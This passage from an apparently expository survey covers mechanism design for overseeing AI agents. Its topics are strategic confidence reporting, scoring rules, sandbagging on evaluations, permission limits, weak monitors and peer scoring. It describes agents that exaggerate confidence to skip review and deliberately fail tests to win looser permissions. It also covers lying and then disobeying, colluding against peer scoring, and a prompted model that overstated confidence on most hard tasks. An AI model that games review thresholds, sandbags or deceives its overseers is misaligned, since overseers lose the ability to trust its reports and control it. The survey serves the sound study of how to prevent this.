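Honest reporting also fails in the first round. If every strategic agent told the truth, every high report would come from an easy task, so the user would put any failure down to bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then claim that it was easy, collect the fee, and probably fail without losing any of her trust. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, provided that the two sides do not settle on final-round behavior that leaves both worse off than necessary.

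How much the agent exaggerates depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Suppose strategic agents always report "high" confidence. If the user starts out 90 percent sure that the agent is honest and 90 percent sure that it is able, a failure lowers her belief in its honesty to 75 percent. She would still delegate next time, so the agent loses no future work by exaggerating and overstates its confidence on every hard task. If she starts at 50 percent on both, a failure lowers her belief in its honesty to 13 percent and she stops delegating.

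In the 50 percent case, a bluff on a hard task earns today's fee but loses tomorrow's with probability 0.85. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on today's fee and 1 − δ the weight it puts on tomorrow's. Bluffing on every hard task pays if

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

which means a δ above 0.46.

A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, because a low report affects its reputation in two ways. It suggests that the agent is honest, since a strategic agent might have bluffed, but also that it is less able, since it found the task hard. If strategic agents always bluffed, a low report would prove honesty, and the user would trust the agent next time. If they seldom bluffed, a low report would mostly count against the agent's ability, and the agent would lose both fees by being candid. In the 50 percent case, the model's equilibrium has the agent bluffing on 65 percent of hard tasks, the rate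 at which a low report leaves the user exactly undecided about trusting it in the next round. Making the agent still more patient changes the user's willingness to trust it after a low report but does not reduce its bluffing.

The user sees outcomes only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can also protect its reputation by getting turned down. If she delegates after high-confidence reports, the agent gets turned down by admitting that the task is hard. There are also equilibria in which the meanings of the reports are reversed. The user is then more likely to delegate after a low report, and strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones. A low report on an easy task helps the agent win the fee, while a high report on a hard task helps keep the user from seeing a likely failure. These equilibria can exist only if the user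 thinks that honest agents are a minority, because honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks.

### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the agent. The prompt told the model that it was an able, strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its fees. It also gave the true chance of success, so the model could not overstate its confidence by honest mistake. The researchers tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on each round, and collected about 4,000 first-round reports. No person took part, because the prompt described the user as a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

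The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98 percent of the easy ones. It called an easy task hard only 33 times, and in 31 of those cases it had estimated that reporting low confidence would earn it more in the next round.

The model also bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to overstate its confidence on every hard task, it did so on 72 percent of them. Its own estimates explain much of the difference. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at 68 percent on average. Even when its reputation was safe, it expected less than half of the next round's fee.

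These instructions nearly told the model to mislead, so the result shows how it plays the game when instructed to maximize fees, not how often agents exaggerate unprompted. The share of hard tasks on which it overstated its confidence also depended heavily on the wording, ranging from 56 to 86 percent across five versions of the prompt.

In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. The researchers asked it 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them several times. Each time, they asked the question once on its own and once inside the game.

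| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Correct answers among reports of at least 90% | 87% | 74% |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

The game raised the model's confidence only slightly. The last row matters more to a user because it measures how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence grew more because of an unexplained fall in accuracy than because of the higher reports, so incentives to exaggerate may not be the whole cause.

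A hypothetical example shows how much a user can lose from such reports. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and every agent reports as the model did in the first test. Delegating an easy task gains her 0.25 over doing it herself, so truthful reports would be worth 0.125 per task. If she takes the model's reports at face value, she gains 0.123 per task from easy tasks reported as easy and loses 0.126 from hard tasks reported as easy, a net loss of about 0.003. Learning the model's habits barely helps her. She then knows that a high report implies a 59.6 percent chance of success, just below the 60 percent she needs, so her best response is never to delegate, and she gets none of the 0.125.

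Arghal and colleagues made this calculation for all 100 combinations, assuming that the user was right about how many agents were honest and able. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68 percent of the gains that honest agents would have brought her. Of that loss, 71 percent came from information that the reports no longer contained, which no user could recover. She could avoid the rest by learning how strategic agents report. Arghal and colleagues also assumed that strategic agents always say "high" in the second round, which the experiment did not measure. They assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although a smaller test found that they bluffed 11 percentage points less often.

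### A user with a private threshold

The user in this game has no private information. The agent knows what her time is worth and what she believes, so it can work out exactly when she will delegate. Arghal and colleagues do not consider a user whose threshold is private, but some inferences about such a user can be drawn from their model.

Suppose that half of all users are busier, and doing a task themselves would cost them 0.70 instead of 0.50. They would delegate whenever the chance of success was above 40 percent. In the 50 percent case, busy users would keep delegating after a failure, while the others would stop. An agent that cannot tell the two groups apart loses the next fee with probability 0.425 instead of 0.85, so it profits from bluffing on every hard task once δ exceeds 0.30. Because busy users tolerate failure, the agent would then have an incentive to mislead the other users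 too.

Unusually strict users would reduce the agent's income but wouldn't make the agent honest. In the last round, "high" is still the agent's best report as long as it is more likely than "low" to bring the fee. It is also unclear whether the agent would gain by first asking users about their thresholds. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a sender who commits in advance to a rule for disclosing information. In that setting, the sender can achieve as much with a single rule for everyone as by tailoring the disclosure to what the receiver says about herself.

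### Paying for accuracy

If the principal will see the outcome, she can pay the agent for accuracy. A scoring rule sets the payment for each combination of report and outcome. The rule is proper if the agent maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives it a lower expected payment.

The best-known strictly proper rule is squared-error scoring, also called the Brier score. It imposes a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the report r and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is

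p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent cannot change the last term, so it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting r = p, which makes the first term zero. If the true chance p is 0.7, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25.

Suppose now that a report of at least 0.9 also lets the agent avoid a review, and that avoiding it is worth 0.04 to the agent. This bonus might be time saved or, for an AI in training, the reward for finishing a task without interruption.

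| True chance of success | Extra penalty for reporting 0.9 | Best report | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.90 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | No |
| 0.95 | — | 0.95 | No |

An agent with a true chance of exactly 0.7 does equally well by exaggerating or telling the truth. Every agent whose true chance is between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9, and every other agent tells the truth. The principal can therefore infer from a report of 0.9 only that the true chance is somewhere in that range.

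In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) give the general condition, which is that under squared-error scoring, an agent below the threshold exaggerates if the bonus is larger than the square of its distance from the threshold. The problem remains if the threshold is replaced by a chance of avoiding review that rises smoothly with the report. The expected score peaks at the truthful report, so a tiny exaggeration lowers it by almost nothing, while the bonus grows in proportion to the exaggeration. Truth is the best report for every p only if the bonus does not depend on the report.

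The principal could catch exaggeration by comparing reports with outcomes, but this takes a lot of data. According to a bound in the paper, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.1 with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. Detecting an overstatement half as large takes four times as many.

An AI may also learn to exaggerate without reasoning about any of this, though this is less certain with a sharp threshold. If its true chance is 0.75, raising its report to 0.80 increases the penalty and still leads to a review. Training that explores only small changes could therefore leave it honest, as Lovén and colleagues acknowledge. When approval rises smoothly with the report, even a small exaggeration increases the AI's expected reward.

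### Raising or hiding the threshold

A principal who knows the size of the bonus can allow for it. If she wants to skip review whenever the true chance is at least 0.7, she should set the threshold at 0.9, because exactly those agents will reach it. More generally, the right threshold is

threshold = desired cutoff + √bonus.

Lovén and colleagues prove that this produces the same decisions she would make if she could see p. But the threshold cannot exceed 1, so a bonus of 0.04 allows cutoffs only up to 0.8. If she wanted a cutoff of 0.9, even a threshold of 1 would let through agents with a true chance of 0.8. She could quadruple the accuracy penalty, which would halve the largest exaggeration that benefits an agent. Bonuses that differ between agents are harder to correct for. An agent with a bonus of 0.01 would exaggerate to 0.9 only if its true chance were at least 0.8, so the same threshold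 would set different cutoffs for different agents.

Even the right threshold restores only the pass-or-fail decision, not the probability of success, p, behind it. This matters if the principal has stakes that nobody else knew when the threshold was set. Suppose success is worth 1 to her and failure is worth −4. Going ahead is then worth p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so she should do it only if p is above 0.8. A report of 0.9 could mean that p is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. If all values in that range are equally likely, going ahead is worth zero on average, and the report is useless to her. If she could see p, she would go ahead only in the half of cases where it is above 0.8, and would gain an average of 0.125 per report.

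A true probability, however, is useful whatever the principal's stakes. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sets out an equivalence that goes back to Savage (1971): every proper scoring rule corresponds to the payoff from a decision based on the report. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) uses this to treat the set of proper rules with bounded scores as equivalent to the set of decision problems with bounded payoffs. An agent paid the principal's payoff therefore has no reason to mislead her. But if she has only one cutoff, every report on the correct side of it pays the same, so this rule may not elicit the exact probability. She would also have to disclose her stakes to write the contract.

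She might do better to keep the threshold secret. Suppose the agent thinks that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. Each additional 0.01 in its report then raises its chance of avoiding review by 5 percentage points. With a bonus of 0.04, the formula of Lovén and colleagues for smooth approval rules gives

overstatement = bonus × slope / 2 = 0.04 × 5 / 2 = 0.1.

Agents with a true chance between 0.75 and 0.9 now report exactly 0.1 more than that chance, those above 0.9 report 1, and those below 0.75 report truthfully. Most of the reports are therefore no longer the same number. A principal who understands the incentive can read 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.95 as 0.85, so hiding her threshold restores much of the information that a public threshold destroys.

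This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has tested it on this case. It works only if she knows the bonus and what the agent believes about her threshold. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes a more modest general result, that concealing how forecasts lead to decisions weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it. An overseer also could not subtract a fixed overstatement in the Confidence Game, because an agent there can only say "high" or "low".

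### Taking away the gain from avoiding review

Boutilier's remedy is to deduct from an expert's pay whatever the expert gains from the decision. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to predict rain. If the mayor deducts the forecaster's gain from the booking whenever she chooses the hall, the forecaster's overall earnings depend only on the accuracy of the forecast.

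In the threshold example, if the principal deducts 0.04 each time a report avoids review, every agent tells the truth. If she deducts only 0.03, agents with a true chance between 0.8 and 0.9 still report 0.9. If she deducts 0.05, some agents above 0.9 report slightly less than that in order to be reviewed. Boutilier proves that when the principal is slightly wrong about the expert's gain, misreporting is limited. The damage is also limited, because agents are most tempted to misreport near the cutoff, where the principal is almost indifferent between her options.

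The expert must also be willing to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to choose the hall anyway could refuse to forecast and keep the favor, unless the pay makes up for it. Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts whose interests are close to the principal's or who have little stake in the decision.

The mayor can score the forecast wherever she holds the ceremony, because she sees whether it rains either way. But a blocked proposal, like the executive's cancelled projects, leaves no outcome to score. If a principal scores only the proposals that go ahead, an agent with a true 0.95 chance of success expects a penalty of 0.0475 if its proposal goes ahead and none if it is blocked. A bonus of 0.04 would not offset that penalty, so even this agent would rather understate its chances. In the Confidence Game, an agent could protect its reputation in the same way, by avoiding evidence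 of failure.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists three known repairs for cases where the principal always follows the advice and sees only the result of the action she chose: randomizing some decisions, compensating the adviser, and scoring the advice against a substitute outcome. For example, she could let one in twenty blocked proposals go ahead at random and count each of their scores twenty times. The average penalty for each report would then be the same as if she had seen every outcome. This is reasonable for corrections to a draft but not for cutting into walls that may be weak, where she would do better to have an engineer examine a sample. When there is no outcome to observe, a designer can score agents on their reports about each other. Neither randomizing nor a substitute outcome removes the bonus for avoiding review, so she would still need to correct for it separately.

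### Helpful, calibrated and autonomous

Lovén and colleagues use these incentives to argue that an agent cannot have three desirable properties at once. A helpful agent always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A calibrated agent reports the true chance that its chosen action will succeed. A fully autonomous agent always acts without needing approval.

For the proof, suppose that in some tasks the most rewarding action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. A helpful agent chooses that action, and a calibrated agent reports the action's true chance of success. The reported chance is below the threshold, so the action goes to review and the agent is not fully autonomous.

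Under a sharp threshold, an agent can still have any two of autonomy, calibration and helpfulness. Suppose a coding agent needs approval whenever it reports confidence below 0.9. Rewriting a module would bring the greatest benefit but has a 0.75 chance of working, while a small patch has a 0.95 chance. The agent can propose the rewrite honestly and wait for approval, which gives up autonomy. It can claim 0.9 and go ahead with the rewrite, which gives up calibration. Or it can apply the patch without asking, which is honest but less helpful. A principal who judged the agent only by its confidence reports would not notice that it had avoided the more valuable work.

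Put this way, the theorem is close to a restatement of its definitions. A threshold is meant to send doubtful actions to review, and a principal who wants that loses little when the agent is not fully autonomous. More substantially, Lovén and colleagues prove that, as long as the bonus is not too large, a sharp threshold is the best rule for the principal and a straight-line rule never is. Under a straight-line rule where the chance of skipping review equaled the report, an agent with a bonus of 0.04 would overstate by only 0.02, and she could easily subtract that. But proposals with a 50 percent chance of success would then skip review 52 percent of the time. The threshold sorts proposals best, but it also gives the agent a reason to lie about them.

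Calibration here means that the agent's reported confidence matches its true chance of success on each task, which is stricter than what most audits check. Suppose an agent has a true chance of success of 0.99 on half of its tasks and 0.85 on the rest, and reports 0.92 every time. It succeeds on 92 percent of tasks, so it passes an audit that compares average confidence with the success rate. But if tasks skip review when reported confidence is above 0.9, none of its tasks are reviewed, although half of them should be.

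To test the incentives, Lovén and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answer 100 questions on mathematics, facts and programming. For each question, a program selected one of up to 32 attempts, favoring accurate confidence and adding a bonus if confidence cleared a threshold. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Without the bonus, choosing among 32 attempts halved the average squared error compared with a single attempt. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as accuracy, the error was 41 percent higher than with no bonus.

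The selected answers also clustered just above the threshold, as the theory predicts. With a threshold of 0.7, on questions the model usually got wrong, 66 percent of selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 percent of single attempts. Two other models gave similar results. But the exaggeration came from the selection program, which had information about which answers were correct. The experiment confirms what the incentives reward but doesn't show that an agent trained under them would learn to exaggerate.

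Lovén and colleagues suggest two ways to keep an agent helpful and calibrated, both of which give up some autonomy. One is commitment, where the principal and the agent settle in advance which tasks the agent may handle alone, and the agent passes the rest to someone competent. A verifier has to block any departure from the plan, because the agent would still gain by exaggerating. The plan also depends on how competent the person who takes over is, and it loses value if that person approves everything without looking.

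The other is to separate the roles. One component chooses the action, and another, called a critic, reports its chance of success. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, not for avoiding review, so it has no incentive to exaggerate and nobody needs to enforce its honesty. A task that falls below the threshold is dropped, whereas under commitment someone else completes it.

The critic must have the information the acting component has. This may be hard to arrange, since the principal asked for a report because she lacked that information. Small errors in the critic's estimates also matter more than its score reflects. Estimates that are off by 0.05 add only 0.0025 to its average squared-error penalty, but the critic can then wrongly pass or block any proposal within 0.05 of the threshold.

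## Screening an AI whose abilities and aims are unknown

The remedies for exaggerated confidence required the principal to know how much the agent gained by avoiding review. A developer may not know a new AI system's aims or abilities. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study which permissions and rewards the developer should offer such a system.

In their model, an agent's type combines its preferences, the actions it can carry out, and its information about the world. "Preferences" can simply be a compact description of consistent behavior, and need not refer to anything inside the system. The principal can test the agent before deployment and make its permissions depend on the results. A test result then serves as a report of the agent's type, and an agent that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, is misreporting it. Bergemann and colleagues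 cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

An agent can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot pass without the ability being tested. For example, an agent that can find a software flaw can pretend not to see it. A good score therefore proves that the agent has the ability, while a bad score is only weak evidence that it lacks it.

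### Lying and disobeying together

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns an agent's reports or test results into instructions, permissions and rewards. There are infinitely many mechanisms, but the revelation principle lets an overseer consider only direct ones, in which the agent reports its type, receives a plan, and does best by telling the truth and following the plan. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome.

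Suppose that capable agents deliberately score 20 out of 50 on a test and receive the same permissions as weak agents. The principal could instead ask agents for their type and promise to treat capable ones as if they had scored 20. A capable agent would have no reason to lie, because it could already have gotten any result of lying by choosing a different score. The principal gains nothing from this honesty, since the agent gets the same permissions it got by sandbagging. But she can conclude that if no arrangement in which agents report truthfully can produce an outcome, no test can produce it either.

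The agent acts after it reports, so the principal also has to consider an agent that lies and then disobeys. Suppose a capable agent can do a difficult audit, do an easy task, or copy a client's data. Copying the data is worth 6 to it. A weak agent can do only the easy task. The principal offers agents that report high ability a reward of 4 for the audit and blocks them from copying data. She offers agents that report low ability 3 for the easy task and doesn't block them, because she assumes they can't copy data.

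| Payoff to a capable agent | Follows instructions | Tries to copy the data |
|---|---|---|
| Reports high ability | 4 | Blocked |
| Reports low ability | 3 | 6 |

The agent gains only if it both lies and disobeys. It loses by lying if it then obeys, and it cannot gain by disobeying if it has told the truth. The simplest fix is to block copying after either report, which leaves an honest weak agent no worse off. Bergemann and colleagues use the same method in their proofs, forbidding every action that an honest agent would not be told to take. This works only if the principal can recognize the forbidden action. If copying looked just like the easy task, the agent would collect the 3 as well, and the principal would have to offer 9 for the audit or pay less for the easy task.

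### Permission limits

Suppose an agent chooses the size of a project. As in the budget example, losses are squared. Only the agent knows the right size, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent wants θ + b, where the bias b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The principal never observes θ, but she can limit the size.

If the limit is L, the agent chooses θ + b when that is allowed and L otherwise, so the limit binds whenever θ is between L − b and 1. The project has the same size in all these cases, and the best single size for them is the middle of the range, (1 + L − b)/2. Setting this equal to L gives L = 1 − b, so the ideal limit is 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.7 for a bias of 0.3.

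If the principal asks agents for their bias and sets the limit accordingly, all of them will say 0.1, because a looser limit never hurts an agent. She has to choose one limit for both. Bergemann and colleagues show that the best one is

L = 1 − √(average of b²) = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78.

| Principal's expected loss | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.0500 |
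| Limit of 0.9 for both | 0.0087 | 0.0633 | 0.0360 |
| Limit of 0.7 for both | 0.0153 | 0.0540 | 0.0347 |
| Limit of 0.78 for both | 0.0108 | 0.0556 | 0.0332 |
| Ideal limit for each | 0.0087 | 0.0540 | 0.0313 |

The common limit cuts her loss by a third compared with no limit. Knowing each agent's bias would reduce her loss by only another 0.0019, so the agent's secrecy does little harm in this example. The more biased agent is worth using only under the limit. Without an agent, she would fix the size at 0.5 and lose 0.083, which is less than she would lose with an unrestricted agent whose bias is 0.3. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational despite moderate misalignment, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

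Bergemann and colleagues prove that when all agents are equally capable and no bias is too large, a single limit does at least as well as any menu of permissions. In any menu that agents answer honestly, more biased agents get permissions at least as loose as those of less biased ones. The principal wants tighter permissions for more biased agents, and the closest she can get is to give every agent the same limit.

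Asking can work when agents differ in ability. Suppose that capable agents can manage projects of any size up to 1, and weak agents only up to 0.95. If capable agents have a bias of 0.1 and weak ones 0.3, the principal can offer a limit of 0.9 to any agent that shows it can manage the largest projects, and 0.7 to the rest. Weak agents would prefer the looser limit but cannot pass the test, and capable agents have no reason to fail it on purpose, since they would get a tighter limit. The principal's loss is 0.0313, the same as if she knew each agent's ability and bias.

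Now suppose that the capable agents have a bias of 0.3 and the weak ones 0.1. The principal would like to give the capable agents the tighter limit, so they deliberately fail the test to get the looser one. She therefore learns nothing from the evaluation and again sets a limit of 0.78 for everyone. Having to set a common limit does not always leave her worse off. If weak agents could manage projects only up to 0.6, she could set a common limit of 0.7, which is the limit she would choose for the capable agents anyway and would never affect the weak ones.

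Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities, considering only upper limits. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the best policy sets the same limit for all agents of moderate ability and a looser one for agents that prove they are extremely capable.

The favorable result depends on knowing how bias varies with ability, which is hard to learn about a new system. If the principal had the relationship backwards, she would set a limit of 0.9 for capable agents with a bias of 0.3 and 0.7 for weak agents with a bias of 0.1. Her loss would be 0.039, more than under any of the common limits in the table. The tests also have to be sound. If weak agents with a bias of 0.3 had seen the answers in advance, every agent would get a limit of 0.9, and she would have done better not to test.

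A developer might also ask whether to put effort into reducing an AI's average bias or finding out what the bias is. In the example, knowing that the agent's bias was exactly 0.2 would reduce the loss from 0.033 to 0.029. Bergemann and colleagues find that the two kinds of effort often reinforce each other, because a better-aligned agent gets more freedom and understanding the agent makes that freedom safer.

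### Proposals that an agent can hold back

An agent can also hide an ability by not mentioning its best idea. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies an agent that can conceal options but not invent them. The principal can evaluate any option the agent shows her, and she makes the final choice.

Suppose a coding agent can always repair a fault by rewriting a module, which is worth 2 to the principal and 5 to the agent. Half the time it also knows of a small patch, worth 6 to her and 3 to the agent. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. If she approves whichever of the agent's proposals is best for her, the agent never mentions the patch, and she gets 2 every time.

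She can do better by announcing that she will approve a rewrite only 60 percent of the time when the agent proposes nothing else. Proposing only the rewrite then gives the agent an average of 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as the patch, so it no longer gains by hiding the patch. Her average payoff rises to ½(0.6 × 2) + ½(6) = 3.6. Refusing a useful proposal 40 percent of the time is worthwhile for her if the probability that the agent knows the patch is greater than one in six.

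The agent gets 3 whether or not it has the better idea. Gan and Li prove that this pattern holds generally when more capable agents have all the options of less capable ones, plus some others. Over any range of ability, the best rule either treats agents as if the principal already knew their options or gives them nothing extra for a better proposal.

The rule works only if she can commit to it, as was true for the executive who wanted honest warnings about failing projects. Once a rewrite arrives alone, she gets 2 if she approves it and 0 if she refuses, so she will be tempted to approve.

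Permission limits raise this problem too. When capable agents are the more biased ones, a principal who saw their honest test results would be tempted to tighten their limit from 0.78 to 0.7. The agents would foresee this and sandbag, so she would not learn what they can do. AI companies publish policies that tie deployment to evaluation results, but these can encourage honest performance only if agents expect the companies to follow them. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what happens when a designer revises the rules in response to an agent's past actions.

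### Scoring agents on each other's reports

A principal who can't check a report against the facts may be able to check it against another agent's report. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents each privately see a signal, "high" or "low". Half the time the situation is good and both see "high". Otherwise it is bad, and one agent, chosen by coin toss, sees "low" while the other sees "high". The principal wants both to act if the situation is good and neither to act if it is bad, but each agent always prefers to act.

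An agent that saw "high" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent also saw "high", while one that saw "low" is certain the other saw "high". The principal therefore treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it with a version of the squared-error rule.

| Score | Other agent reports "high" | Other agent reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "high" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
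| Reports "low" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw "high" expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. An agent that saw "low" expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The principal also deducts whatever an agent gains from acting and forbids any action other than the one she prescribes. She then gets the right outcome every time.

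Bergemann and colleagues prove that such scoring can implement any plan the agents can carry out, as long as different types have different beliefs about the other agents. The score has to outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. If a lie were worth 10, the principal would have to multiply the scores above by 45. If two types differed only in that one put the chance of a "high" report at 50 percent and the other at 51 percent, the advantage of honesty would shrink to 0.0002, and she would have to multiply the scores by 50,000. Bergemann and colleagues make the strong assumption that rewards for AI are free and unlimited, which is more plausible for numbers in a training program than for anything a principal could offer an agent already at work.

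Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller could use buyers' beliefs about one another to capture nearly all their gains, and economists have studied the assumptions behind this result since then. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) lists conditions under which it can fail, including risk aversion, collusion, and limits on what participants can pay or lose. It also fails when people with different stakes hold the same beliefs. An AI that wants to help and one that wants to seize control might both think that 90 percent of other AIs are helpful, and no score based on that belief could separate them.

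Lopomo and colleagues add that the designer must know the agents' beliefs fairly precisely. Slight uncertainty does no harm, but if the beliefs she considers possible for different types overlap enough, she may have to offer everyone the same contract.

Even when these conditions hold, a babbling equilibrium may exist alongside the honest one. In the example with two agents, suppose each ignores what it has seen and reports "high" five times out of six. Either report then has an expected score of 2/3, so neither agent gains by changing. Honest agents would also average 2/3, but with babbling agents the principal gets the right outcome only half the time. Colluding agents could score 7/9 each if they could hold each other to always reporting "high". Bergemann and colleagues show only that honesty is an equilibrium, and they leave collusion to later work.

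*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tries a related method on language models. The method rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict what other models will say. If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average payoff. Qiu, Carroll and Allen call the shared prior unrealistic, and prove that a large and diverse pool of models can approximately replace it.

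Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that deceptive training had made less truthful. Further training with these rewards recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. When they instead asked a model to judge answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The experts in these tests reported their predictions honestly. The results concern truthful answers to questions and do not show that the method can discover what an AI wants or which abilities it is hiding.

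### A weak monitor for a stronger agent

A principal may trust a less capable AI more than a highly capable one and use it as a monitor. In another model from Bergemann and colleagues, the monitor cannot do the stronger agent's job and does not know the right action, but it learns the agent's bias, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning. The monitor also has its own bias, w.

The principal can give the monitor different powers. The monitor might only approve or reject the stronger agent, with the project's size fixed at 0.5 if it rejects. It might instead choose which sizes the agent may select, or attach a reward to every size. For the agent in the earlier example, whose bias is 0.1 or 0.3, the principal's average losses are as follows.

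| What the monitor controls | Monitor's bias 0 | Monitor's bias 0.1 | Monitor's bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Permitted sizes | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| Rewards | 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Without oversight the loss is 0.050, and approval barely reduces it. An unbiased monitor rejects the agent whose bias is 0.3, but a monitor with a bias of 0.1 or 0.2 approves both agents. The common limit of 0.78 needs no monitor and reduces the loss to 0.033. But the monitor here approves or rejects the agent as a whole before anyone knows the right size, so the comparison gives little evidence about reviewing individual projects.

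Rewards are more powerful because they change what the agent wants to do without restricting how it uses its knowledge. The monitor picks a reward of −2(b − w)a for a project of size a. The agent then maximizes

−(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a,

which is greatest at a = θ + w. The monitor's bias has replaced the agent's own, and the principal loses w². In this example she should prefer the common limit if the monitor's bias is above about 0.18.

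Bergemann and colleagues also find a way to remove the monitor's bias. The principal writes one reward schedule for each bias the stronger agent might have, and the monitor can only choose among them. The right schedule exactly cancels the agent's bias. But suppose a monitor with a bias of 0.1 finds an agent with a bias of 0.3. If there is also a schedule for 0.2, the monitor would prefer it, because it would leave the agent with the same bias as the monitor, 0.1.

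To prevent this, every schedule also offers rewards for a project that is far too large, such as one of size 1.6, and for an equally extreme choice at the other end of the scale. The rewards are set so that the agent has no reason to choose either if the monitor picks the right schedule. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the agent chooses 1.6 whenever the right size is above 0.9. That triples the monitor's loss, from 0.010 to 0.030, so the monitor picks the right schedule and the principal loses nothing. The principal needs to know only an upper bound on the monitor's bias.

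However, the monitor must diagnose the stronger agent perfectly. If it honestly mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the agent still jumps to 1.6 in a tenth of cases. The principal then loses 0.051, compared with 0.009 under a schedule without the absurd options, which are there to deter a dishonest monitor.

### When aims change or cannot be discovered

These mechanisms assume that the agent's preferences are the same in testing and in use. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that larger models choose more consistently, but they acknowledge that an AI's measured preferences can depend on its prompt. If an agent's bias is 0.1 in testing and 0.3 after deployment, the principal's loss rises from 0.009 to 0.063 under the limit of 0.9 chosen for the original bias. With a reward schedule that cancelled the original bias, her loss rises from zero to 0.04.

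If an overseer cannot reliably learn the agent's aims, she can limit the effect of its advice. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may want to help or to harm, and a designer who decides which facts about patients to give the AI. In their example, 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0.

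Suppose the designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI says so, and the average payoff is 0.4. At worst, the AI lies and says that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer cannot detect the lie because it matches the known share of patients who need treatment, 40 percent. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6.

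The overseer can reduce the danger by giving the AI only attributes that pick out rare groups. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1 percent of them from the rest, a hostile AI can cause at most 1 percent of patients to receive the wrong treatment. But a helpful AI can then do correspondingly little good. How rare the groups should be depends on how likely she thinks the AI is to be hostile.

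### Paying to check a few proposals

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who must choose one of several options and can pay to learn what any of them is worth to her before deciding. The agent already knows what each is worth to her, but it has its own favorites and may lie.

In one of the paper's examples, each of n options is worth 1 to the overseer with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing, and an inspection costs 2/n. If n is 100 and she searches alone, each inspection costs 0.02 and has only a 1 percent chance of finding a good option, so she does best to pick one blindly, for an expected payoff of 0.01. She could instead ask the agent for one proposal and promise to inspect it and accept it only if it is good. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one good option exists. If so, the agent will propose whichever good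 option it likes best, because a bad one would bring it nothing. She needs only one inspection because the agent has already done the searching, so her expected payoff is at least 0.63 − 0.02 = 0.61.

Without the check, the agent could propose its favorite option and claim that it was good. If its tastes were unrelated to the overseer's interests, she would be back to 0.01. But inspection is not always worthwhile. If every option is worth 1 or 0 with equal odds and each inspection lowers her payoff by 1, she can never gain by checking, while picking blindly brings 0.5 on average.

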